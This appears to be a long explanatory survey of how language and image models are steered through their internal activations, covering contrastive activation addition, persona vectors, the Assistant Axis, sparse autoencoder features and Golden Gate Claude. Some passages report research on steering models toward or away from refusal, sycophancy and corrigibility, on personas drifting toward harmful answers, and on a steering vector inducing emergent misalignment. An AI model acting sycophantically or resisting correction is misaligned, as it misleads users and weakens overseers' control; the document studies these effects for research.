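# Interactive steering of large language models and diffusion models

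## What steering a generative model means

Interactive steering is a family of methods for controlling generative models, the AI systems that produce text and images. A person changes something about how the model generates, looks at the result, and adjusts again. The controls are sliders, dashboards, painted regions of a picture, or named features inside the model, and they usually supplement a written prompt.

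Suppose someone asks a language model for a short message to a team channel about a successful project launch, and the draft has the right content but reads too casually. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool with a "Formality" slider for this kind of request. The user drags the slider to the right from zero and gets a more formal draft some seconds later, without changing the prompt. The slider sets a single number. At every step of generation, the software multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that number and adds the result to the model's internal state.

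It is not obvious why adding numbers inside a model should make its prose more formal. The answer depends on how these models compute.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current language models are transformers, which convert each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then revise that vector at each of a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer.

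A layer has two working parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each token separately. Both write to the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads from and adds to. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the traffic this way: each token has a residual stream of its own, attention reads the streams of that token and all earlier ones, and the MLP reads only the current one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the whole update as

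hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the stream after layer l, and h′ₗ is the stream once attention has added its part. (They leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, for simplicity.) The important sign here is the plus. No layer replaces the stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything that the layers have added so far.

Steering by addition is possible because a model's layers add their outputs to a shared sum, which later layers take as input. If a program adds a vector to that sum at layer 21, layer 22 receives it together with the contributions of the first 20 layers. Later layers may amplify the vector, counteract it or not use it, but they have no separate channel that identifies it as coming from outside the model.

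After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. When the model is steered, the push applies at each pass. Every altered token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a small push early in a message can greatly change the text by the end.

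### How a diffusion model produces an image

A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in stages. During training, a program mixes real pictures with noise in known proportions, and a network learns to undo the mixing. *MiniDog* (2026), which describes a text-to-image model small enough to train on four consumer graphics cards, gives the mixture as

zₜ = αₜz₀ + σₜε

where z₀ is the clean picture, ε is the noise and t runs from 0 (all picture) to 1 (all noise). In the simplest schedule αₜ = 1 − t and σₜ = t, so that halfway along the network sees picture and noise in equal parts.

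The denoiser is the network that removes the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly; each stage is called a timestep. At each timestep, the denoiser takes in the current noisy picture, the timestep and a representation of the prompt, and estimates the noise, the clean picture or the velocity that leads from one to the other. Many recent models are called flow matching models, but *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (Feng et al., 2026) treats them as differing from diffusion models mainly in the path between noise and data and in what the network predicts. The number of timesteps varies widely. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler et al.) uses image models that run in 1, 4, 20 or 25 steps.

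Most of these models follow the approach of *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). They denoise a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, and a decoder then converts the finished latent to pixels. By the dimensions in the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the first version of Stable Diffusion shrinks height and width eightfold and replaces three colour channels with four latent ones, so the denoiser processes 48 times fewer numbers. A separate network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into vectors for the denoiser, whose attention layers let each part of the picture draw on them.

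For years the standard denoiser was a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the grid of image values in stages and then enlarges it again. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), Peebles and Xie showed that a transformer could replace it. *Redirecting the Flow* (2026) classifies Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL as U-Net models and Stable Diffusion 3 as a transformer model. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and processes each patch through a residual stream, much as a language model processes a token.

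FLUX.1 is a diffusion transformer that often appears in work on steering. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) used it to generate images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The model represented each image as 4,096 patches, with 3,072 numbers per patch, and passed them through 57 blocks of layers. The first 19 blocks keep text and image in separate residual streams that exchange information through shared attention (*SHIFT*, 2026), and the remaining 38 process text and image together. An activation in such a model belongs to a patch, a layer and a timestep, and a control can be limited to particular patches, layers or timesteps. For instance, painting a region can limit the change to the patches it covers.

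### Directions, and where they fail

Treat the 3,072 numbers of one activation as coordinates, and the activation becomes a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that some properties of a text or image correspond to directions in that space. Barez and colleagues spell out two consequences. The projection of an activation onto the direction measures, roughly, how strongly the property is present. And adding a multiple of the direction to the activation shifts the model's behaviour to match:

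h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering direction and α is the steering strength, the signed number that a slider usually sets. If positive α makes a draft more formal, negative α should make it more casual.

The idea is older than today's language models. In 2013 researchers noticed that in some models the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented gender. The pattern held unevenly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

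Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature as a direction, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. Known counterexamples count against the strong form. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the failed case was never among the "some". Lee and colleagues propose stating the claim for one model, one layer, one property and one set of inputs. The choice of property alone can determine the result. Researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off activations, on a network that had learned the board game Othello. The probes distinguished black stones from white with 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's.

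The days of the week are the best-known exception to the idea that features are single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the seven days in a circle and use it for calendar arithmetic. They also interpreted the circle as continuous, with times of day filling the gaps between the days. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this interpretation, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the circle seems to consist of seven separate states with nothing meaningful in between. Neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart, but adding a clock time to the sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day barely changed the hour that the model predicted.

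This matters for slider design because users expect a sensible result at every position. Images allow a more direct check, because one can prompt the model for the in-between cases. Butt and colleagues prompted FLUX.1 for straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, each time from the same starting noise, and did the same for other graded attributes such as age. The activations for the middle grades lay off the straight line between the two ends. In the example they show, moving along that line kept the starting attribute for a while, then changed abruptly to the final one.

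Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. That seems right, and it is less of a problem for steering than one might expect. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weights to Activations* that steering does not need perfect linearity, only places in the model where adding a vector has a predictable effect. Whether a given control has found such a place must be tested by experiment.

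### Where a control can act

Activations are one of four places at which a person or a program can intervene.

| Place | In a language model | In an image model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Reword the instruction or add examples | Reword the description |
| Prompt representation | Put learned vectors, a "soft prompt", in front of the input | Shift the vectors that the text encoder produces |
| Activations | Add a steering direction to the residual stream | Add a direction, or edit a feature, inside the denoiser |
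| Weights | Retrain the model, or train a small set of added weights | Train a concept slider: added weights that move one attribute, with an adjustable scale |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They stay the same from one request to the next, while the model computes new activations for each one. Ostermann and colleagues reserve the word "steering" for changes to activations and treat it as one form of model adaptation, alongside prompting and fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Of the criteria they use to compare these methods, specificity and reversibility matter most for a person at a control panel. Specificity is how little a change affects unrelated behaviour, and reversibility is how easily the change can be undone. Full fine-tuning is hard to undo because it overwrites the original weights, whereas a program can switch off an added vector or a separate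 set of added weights.

A user who drags a "Formality" slider in a writing tool may have no way to tell whether it changes the prompt, as some sliders do, or the model's activations. The difference still matters because it affects what can go wrong and what can be concluded when the slider works.

To be interactive, steering must let the user see the current setting of each control, change its strength by degrees, and get the result soon enough to guide the next adjustment. Adding a vector once in a batch experiment is steering but hardly interactive. Mallavarapu and Gu's tool took about 15 seconds on average to redraft after a slider moved, which is tolerable for a short message but would be tiresome for a long one. Image models that need only one or a few timesteps have a speed advantage, and Surkov and colleagues put demonstrations online in which visitors edit internal features of such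 models live. They find those features with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separately adjustable parts.

The last requirement is that users can return to an earlier result. Setting the strength to zero restores the model's ordinary computation but does not by itself restore the earlier draft, because generation usually involves random choices. The software must either save the old output or repeat the same random choices. DimSteer saves drafts, so a writer who returns to an earlier slider position gets the earlier text.

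### Three claims about one slider

Saying that the Formality slider "works" could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The modest claim is that the control changes the output, for example that drafts at a strength of +1 are more formal than drafts at zero. A control's target effect is the change it is meant to produce. Checking for it requires comparing outputs at several settings, over enough prompts to rule out chance.

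A further claim is that the control changes only what it should. A more formal announcement might also have side effects, such as being longer, omitting the congratulations or giving the wrong launch date. When moving one attribute also moves another, as when a slider for age also changes hairstyle, the attributes are entangled. A slider can have a strong effect on its target and still change other things, and users can notice when it does. Mallavarapu and Gu asked participants to rate separately whether the text changed as they expected and whether the sliders changed only what the labels described.

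The most ambitious claim is that the control reveals what the model represents, for example that the model has something like a concept of formality and encodes it as the steering direction. Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a property can be read from the activations and whether the model's later computation uses it. Showing the first does not establish the second. Successful steering is evidence of use, but limited evidence. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that steers models towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways, across other layers, that nobody has identified. Locating the mechanism behind a behaviour also does not guarantee reliable control over it.

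The name on a DimSteer slider is a guess by a second language model, which compares sample drafts from the two ends of a direction and proposes a word for the difference. A name such as "formality" describes only those drafts, and moving along the direction may also change much else about the text.

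## Building a steering direction from contrasting examples

In most steering work, a researcher chooses a property to control, collects examples with and without it, and computes a direction from the difference in activations. DimSteer instead finds a direction first and names it afterwards.

### From examples to a vector

The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Define the behaviour narrowly enough that two readers would sort examples the same way.
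2. Write pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible.
3. Run each text through the model and record the activation at one layer and one token position.
4. In each pair, subtract the activation without the behaviour from the activation with it, then average the differences.
5. Rescale the average to a standard length, so that a given strength means the same for every control.
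6. During generation, multiply the result by the steering strength and add it to the model's activations at the chosen layer.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is the best-known version. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied it to two chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and to seven behaviours. These included refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the facts) and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question in two copies that end with different answer letters. In a corrigibility question, for instance, the developers want the model to use more slang and ask whether it consents. One copy ends with the letter for yes, the other with the letter for no. The software records the activation at that letter, the only token at which the copies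 differ. The steering direction for layer L is

v = (1/|D|) Σ [a_L(p, c₊) − a_L(p, c₋)]

where D is the set of pairs, p is the question, c₊ is the letter that matches the behaviour, c₋ is the other letter, and a_L is the activation at layer L. Both copies contain the same question, so most of what the question contributes should cancel in the subtraction. Panickssery and colleagues then gave the vectors for all seven behaviours the same length and added them at every token after the user's prompt. Making one vector took less than five minutes on a single graphics card, because the model only has to read the examples and does not train on them.

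On 50 new corrigibility questions, the larger model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector at strength +1 raised this to 0.83, and −1 lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, the probability of the sycophantic answer started at 0.63 and fell slightly at both settings, to 0.60 at +1 and 0.56 at −1, so a sound procedure can still produce a vector that doesn't reliably raise and lower the behavior.

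The arithmetic is easier to follow with activations of two numbers instead of thousands. Take three pairs:

| Pair | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| 3 | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Mean | (3, 1) | (1.33, 0.33) | (1.67, 0.67) |

Suppose the model computes the activation (1, 3) while writing. Adding the mean difference at strength 2, without rescaling it, gives (1, 3) + 2 × (1.67, 0.67), or about (4.33, 4.33). If the mean difference is first rescaled to length one, it becomes (0.93, 0.37), and the same change requires a strength of about 3.6. Slider values in two tools are therefore comparable only if both tools rescale in the same way.

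CAA built on two methods from 2023. Activation Addition took the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts and added it at the start of the new text. Panickssery and colleagues wrote that it did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, and that its developers had tried it only on GPT-2-XL, an older and smaller model. Inference-time intervention, which aimed at truthfulness, used linear probes to find the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) whose activations best predicted whether an answer was true, and shifted only those heads' activations. CAA instead used hundreds of prompt pairs and shifted the whole residual stream at one layer.

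### Other ways to obtain the direction

The difference of means is still the most common way to make a steering vector for a language model, according to *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies the technique to a network trained on particle physics. The method does not require paired examples. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) notes that one can average the positive and negative examples separately, then subtract the negative average from the positive one. Pairs help because they hold the topic and wording constant.

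There is also a mathematical argument for it. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the mean difference is the vector v that minimises

E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

which is the average squared distance between a shifted negative activation, h₋ + v, and its positive partner, h₊. The result follows almost directly from what a mean is, and it concerns activations, not text. A vector that brings activations close to the right place on average might still change the output too little, or change other things too. Im and Li's experiments do point the same way, though. On refusal questions, a chat model steered with the mean difference chose the intended answer 90% of the time, against 80% with probe weights and 64% with principal components.

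Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, but that direction may reflect something other than the behaviour. Standard PCA subtracts the average before measuring variation, and when the points are pair differences, that average is the mean-difference vector. In the toy example, the only variation left is the oddity of pair 2. The top component is (0.45, −0.89), about 85 degrees away from the mean difference and so nearly useless for steering. Without the subtraction, the same three differences give (0.94, 0.33), almost the mean-difference direction. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* describes a version that flips the sign of each difference at random. Over many pairs, this brings the average close to zero, so subtracting it does little harm. Such details may explain why reports conflict. Panickssery and colleagues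 cite evidence that PCA and mean differences give similar vectors, while Im and Li found PCA directions nearly perpendicular to the one that separated corrigible from incorrigible answers.

The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, since v and −v describe the same line. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, projects both groups of examples onto the component and reverses it if the negative group scores higher. Without this check, turning a slider up might weaken the behaviour instead of strengthening it. PCA is most useful for exploring a collection of activations when nobody has labelled them or chosen a behaviour in advance.

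The weights of a linear probe trained on the positive and negative activations can also serve as the steering direction. In the toy example, the classifier that leaves the widest gap between the two groups has the direction (0.71, 0.71), 23 degrees from the mean difference. A probe accounts for how the groups spread out, whereas the mean difference uses only their centres. This makes little difference when the groups are well separated. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty in the Qwen model, where the groups overlapped more, it was 0.80.

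A probe supplies a threshold between the two groups as well as a direction, and a program can use the threshold to decide when to intervene. But a probe is trained to tell examples apart, which is a different task from changing what the model writes. In Wu, Arora and colleagues' *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for both tasks, linear probes were among the best methods at detecting a concept and among the worst at steering towards it. Im and Li add that training on few examples can move the probe's weights away from the mean difference, and that the length of the weight vector is a poor guide to how strongly to steer.

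### Directions that a program trains

A program can also search for a vector that produces the desired text, instead of comparing activations. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the vector by gradient descent to make the target responses more probable. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, trains a single vector w both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it. For each token it computes a detection score, ReLU(h · w), where h is the token's activation and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. During training it multiplies w by the average of the k highest scores in the text and adds the result to every activation. The training objective rewards the target response and penalises scores outside the top k, so that only a few relevant tokens score highly. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

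The main advantage of training is that it optimizes the vector directly for the desired output. It takes more computation than averaging and requires target responses, not just labels. A trained vector that works is also weaker evidence about what the model represents, because training accepts any vector that produces the right text, regardless of how it does so.

Another possible target is what a prompt does inside the model. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took responses that a model had written under an instruction such as one to be sycophantic. They ran each response through the model twice, once after the instruction and once without it, and subtracted the activations token by token. The instruction moved some tokens strongly and others barely at all, unlike CAA, which pushes every token equally. Their Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) models imitate this pattern:

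h′ = h + α · ReLU(h · w + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and w and b determine how strongly to steer each token based on its activation. In one version, training minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those the prompt produced.

Heyman and Vandeputte's results show the separate effects of training a vector and varying its strength token by token. They steered at a single layer towards three undesirable traits and compared methods at equal coherence, using a model to score both the traits and coherence. For Llama-3.2-3B, a mean-difference vector reached a trait score of 46, a constant vector trained on the prompt's activations reached 79, and PSR, which varies the strength, reached 91. For Qwen2.5-7B the scores were 75, 72 and 83, so training a constant vector did not help there but varying the strength did. PSR's training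 error hardly fell for several kinds of formatting instruction, which suggests that those instructions do not act along a single direction.

All of these methods need new examples for every new control. HyperSteer, by Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), trains a second network to produce the direction from a written description, such as a request for output in C++ syntax. This network starts as a shortened copy of the model it will steer. The best version also takes that model's activations on the user's prompt as input, so it can produce a different direction for each prompt. Sun and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 descriptions and tested it on 500 new ones. With the smaller of two Gemma models, it scored 0.61 out of 2 on the new descriptions and 0.74 on descriptions from its training. A version without access to the user's prompt scored 0.37 on the new descriptions.

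This would be useful in interactive tools because a user could create a slider that nobody had prepared by typing its name. But the training descriptions all came from labels for the learned features of Gemma models, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that harder and more complex concepts remain untested. Training the second network takes a lot of compute compared with averaging a few hundred activations, so the approach makes sense only when people will want many different controls.

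### Varying the intervention

The simplest way to use a direction is to add a fixed multiple of it to the activation, but this also changes the activation's length. In the toy example, the length grows from about 3.2 at (1, 3) to about 6.1 at (4.33, 4.33). Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text, and suggested that steering fewer, better-chosen tokens might allow a stronger effect without degrading the text more.

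*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates an activation, changing its direction but keeping its length. For example, turning (1, 3) by 25 degrees towards the steering direction gives about (2.17, 2.30), which still has a length of about 3.2. A slider for rotation is naturally set as an angle. Unlike constant addition, rotation has a limit, which it reaches when the activation points along the steering direction.

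A gate determines where steering is applied. PSR has a soft gate, because its strength falls to zero at tokens where h · w + b is negative. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* uses a probe's threshold to select the tokens that need intervention. *VISPA* (2026), a system for steering models towards particular human values, adjusts the strength for each input according to a probe's confidence, with the goal of using the lowest strength that will produce the value. Gates can leave text unchanged when it already has the desired property, but they make a slider's effect harder to predict, because the same position may change one draft a lot and another not at all.

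A cap limits how far an activation may lie along a direction. It leaves activations within the permitted range unchanged and moves the others to the boundary. The main example comes from research on the persona that a model adopts in conversation.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Writing hundreds of contrasting pairs by hand is slow. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published persona vectors, a method that automates this work for personality traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the user supplies only a plain-language description of the trait. The steering direction is again a difference of means.

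Heyman and Vandeputte reused the pipeline. For each trait, it generates 20 training questions, 20 evaluation questions, five instructions that encourage the trait and five that encourage its opposite. It puts each instruction before each training question, which makes one set of 100 prompts for the trait and another for its opposite. The model answers every prompt ten times, producing 1,000 responses for each set. Model judges then score each response for the trait and for coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte discarded incoherent responses, "positive" responses that did not show the trait and "negative" ones that did. A model may ignore an instruction to be evil, and without this filter its polite answer would be averaged with the evil ones.

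Every positive response follows an instruction to show the trait, so the vector may partly encode having received such an instruction, and the filter cannot remove this difference between the two sides. Applying the vector while the model answers the evaluation questions without any instruction at least tests whether the vector changes behaviour by itself. According to the textbook, one can also subtract the vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced by accident, or measure activations along it to monitor the trait. A later project built ten such vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality trait.

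In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the approach from single traits to a model's whole persona. They wrote 275 roles, such as gamer and oracle, with the help of a language model. Each role had five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. They also collected 1,200 responses from the model without an assigned role, using neutral system prompts or none. A judge removed responses in which the model did not play its assigned role. For each role that remained, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all response tokens.

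The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average for the roles that the model fully played. PCA on the role averages produced a similar direction without a label for the default persona. Its top component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the axis at the middle layer of all three models tested. Lu and colleagues still recommend the subtraction for other models, because the largest variation is not guaranteed to concern the Assistant in every model.

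Pushing a model away from the Assistant end made it more likely to claim a human name and life history or, at greater strength in some models, to write mystical prose. Models also drifted that way without steering. In simulated conversations they stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code, but moved away from it during therapy-like talks and discussions of their own nature. A constant push towards the Assistant would act even when nothing was wrong. Lu and colleagues instead set a floor under the activation's position on the axis:

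h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

When v is scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, and τ is the floor. If the position is above τ, the minimum is zero and h does not change. Otherwise, the formula adds just enough of v to reach τ. With the toy direction (0.93, 0.37) and a floor of 3, the activation (3, 1) is at 3.16 and does not change, while (1, 3) is at 2.04 and moves to about (1.89, 3.36).

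Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the positions in their collected responses, and applied it at eight late layers of Qwen 3 32B and sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona willing to help with something harmful. It caused no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the floor using results on these same tests, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new prompts, although they also tried the setting in longer individual conversations. They report that the average Assistant response lies at about the same position as the floor, which implies that the cap often acts in ordinary conversation too. The floor also depends on the data used to set it, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages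 in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages.

### Faults in the examples

Subtraction cancels only what the two sides share, so if formal examples are usually longer than casual ones, the "formality" direction will also contain length. In the toy example, the second coordinate of the mean difference comes entirely from pair 2. If that coordinate tracked length, this one badly matched pair would make the slider also add 1.33 to length at strength 2. With 300 pairs and the same single fault, the slider would add only about 0.01. If every pair had the fault, using more pairs would not reduce the effect.

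Length causes another problem when the software averages over many tokens, because long texts then count for more than short ones. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, avoided this by averaging within each prompt first and then across prompts. They also ran identical prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning, so that no difference in wording could enter the subtraction. Even with these controls, the vector they got from fine-tuning on insecure computer code made the original model give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming.

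When a language model writes the examples, the positive and negative sets can easily differ by accident in topic and authorship. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive responses, using instructions from a field that suited the concept. The model under test wrote the negative responses, using a mixture of general, coding and mathematical instructions. AxBench reused this mixture for every concept, which saved money. A mean difference computed from such data may reflect differences in the two models' writing styles and in subject matter, as well as the concept.

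Multiple-choice pairs control topic and length well, but they introduce an artefact. Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always separated by answer letter, A or B, whatever the letters meant. If A were usually the corrigible answer, the vector would largely be a preference for A. Using each letter equally often for the behaviour cancels this effect. The researchers also plotted the activations to see whether the examples separated by behaviour too. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, the examples separated by behaviour at layer 10 but not at layer 9, so a vector from layer 9 would probably have captured little about refusal.

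The number of examples ranges from one pair in Activation Addition to the 6,000 prompts that Cao and colleagues used. Random errors in an average shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so the first few hundred bring most of the benefit. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) used 250 pairs by default for each of 36 behaviours.

Braun also wrote the pairs in seven ways, varying the prompts around the same questions. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions, yet they steered about equally well and tended to fail on the same behaviours. How closely the individual pair differences agreed with one another was a better guide to success. The exact wording of the examples may therefore not matter much to someone building a slider. But the result makes it hard to treat any one working vector as the model's own representation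 of a behaviour, because other vectors work about as well.

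## Finding a control among a model's learned features

Contrasting examples yield one direction, for a behaviour that someone must choose before collecting the examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of many directions, called features, from unlabelled text. A person who wants a control then searches the dictionary for a feature that fits. Each feature's direction is fixed after training, but its activation varies from token to token.

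### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE is a small separate network. A researcher runs a large amount of text through a language model, records the activations at one layer, and trains the SAE to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few dictionary entries. The language model's own weights do not change. In the notation used so far, the two halves of the network that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe are

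a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation h into a long list, a, with one activity level per feature. The decoder turns this list into ĥ, an approximation of h, by multiplying each active feature's direction by its activity and adding up the results, plus a constant. Each feature's direction is a column of the matrix W_dec.

The function σ applies the sparsity rule. A common choice, JumpReLU, sets an activity to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned in training. Other SAEs keep only the k highest activities for each token. Training typically minimises

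‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · S(a)

where S(a) grows with the number or size of the active entries. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance. A high λ gives short lists and a worse copy of the activation.

The dictionary needs a sparsity rule because it has more directions than the activation has numbers, so there are endless ways to write an activation as a sum of them. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, an activation has 2,304 numbers, and Arad and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer. The rule favours sums with few parts. Researchers hope that people will recognise those parts, and they often do, but neither term of the objective measures whether the parts match concepts or how they affect what the model writes next.

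The reconstruction is never perfect. The difference, ε = h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error, and it contains whatever the dictionary missed.

### How features get their names

After training, the features have numbers but no names. To name one, software runs the SAE over a large body of text and collects the passages in which the feature is most active. A person or a language model then reads these passages and writes a short description. For a dictionary of millions of features, using a language model is the only practical option. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing and steering features, once turned this task into a game and collected more than 10,000 explanations from users, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

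The examples that activate a feature most strongly can give the wrong idea of it. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, named one feature after the Golden Gate Bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. A label may describe a feature's strong activations well and the rest badly, so some weaker examples are worth reading too. Descriptions written by a model add further errors. According to earlier work that Arad and colleagues cite, they cover text that doesn't activate the feature and miss text that does.

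A label can also come from the feature's likely effect on the output. The logit lens treats the feature's decoder direction as if it were the model's final activation and lists the tokens that would score highest. For one feature at layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model, the top five tokens are all forms of the word "hair".

### Turning a feature into a slider

Someone who wants a formality control can type "formal" into a search box, compare the labels that match, read the examples for each candidate and pick one. The software then sets that feature to a chosen activity while the model writes. If the feature's current activity is aᵢ, its new value is c and its decoder direction is dᵢ, the activation becomes

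h′ = h + (c − aᵢ) dᵢ

Setting a feature to a chosen value is often called clamping. If the feature is at 2 for some token and the user sets it to 10, the software adds 8 times the feature's direction. If the feature is at 0, the software adds 10 times the direction. Clamping therefore changes tokens less when they already have the property, whereas CAA adds the same vector to every token.

The formula keeps the reconstruction error. Suppose h is a two-number activation, (1.3, 1.5), and the only active feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activity of 2. With no constant, the reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6) and the error is (0.1, −0.1). Raising the activity to 10 changes the reconstruction to (6, 8). Adding the error back gives (6.1, 7.9), the same as adding 8 times the direction to h. If the software passed on only the reconstruction, the model would lose the error at every token, even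 with the slider at the feature's natural value. Any damage from that loss would look like an effect of the control.

Implementations of this step differ, which is another reason slider values in two tools may not be comparable. Arad and colleagues raised a feature's activity by a multiple of the highest activity that any feature had on the prompt, and passed on the reconstruction without adding back its error. In the bias study described below, Anthropic added a constant multiple of the feature's direction.

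### Golden Gate Claude and a test on social bias

The Golden Gate Bridge feature made this kind of steering famous. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, including one that was active on both mentions and pictures of the bridge. Anthropic reported that the feature's neighbours in the dictionary included features for Alcatraz Island, the Golden State Warriors and the Hitchcock film *Vertigo*. In May 2024 the company turned the bridge feature up and briefly let the public talk to the resulting model (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*). Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

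This showed that a feature can change the output. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether steering with features also has unintended effects. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, none of the features had much effect on accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable.

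Even within the safe range, the labels were a poor guide to the features' effects. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, so a user who expected it to reduce bias would have moved the slider the wrong way. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

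A feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" gave better results. Setting it to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the overall bias score by about 3%, without lowering accuracy on the bias test. All of these figures are somewhat noisy, because Anthropic estimated them from ten sampled answers per question. Anthropic also applied steering to both the question and the answer, which may have changed how the model interpreted the question. In a small additional experiment on abortion and immigration, prompts were about as specific in their effects as features were, so some of the spillover may come from how the model associates political opinions, whatever the method of control.

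### Features that detect and features that produce

Anthropic picked its features by the text that activated them, and concluded that a feature's effect when turned up is not guaranteed to match that text. The SAE's encoder detects a pattern in the model's activations. Adding the decoder direction tests how later layers respond to that direction, which the SAE's training objective does not measure.

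Arad and colleagues describe two features that behaved differently when turned up. One, at layer 8, is active on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no useful effect, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Turning up the other, a hair feature at layer 22, to a suitable strength changed a sentence about a woman in the distance into one about a girl with messy hair. At a higher strength, the model repeated "hair" and little else.

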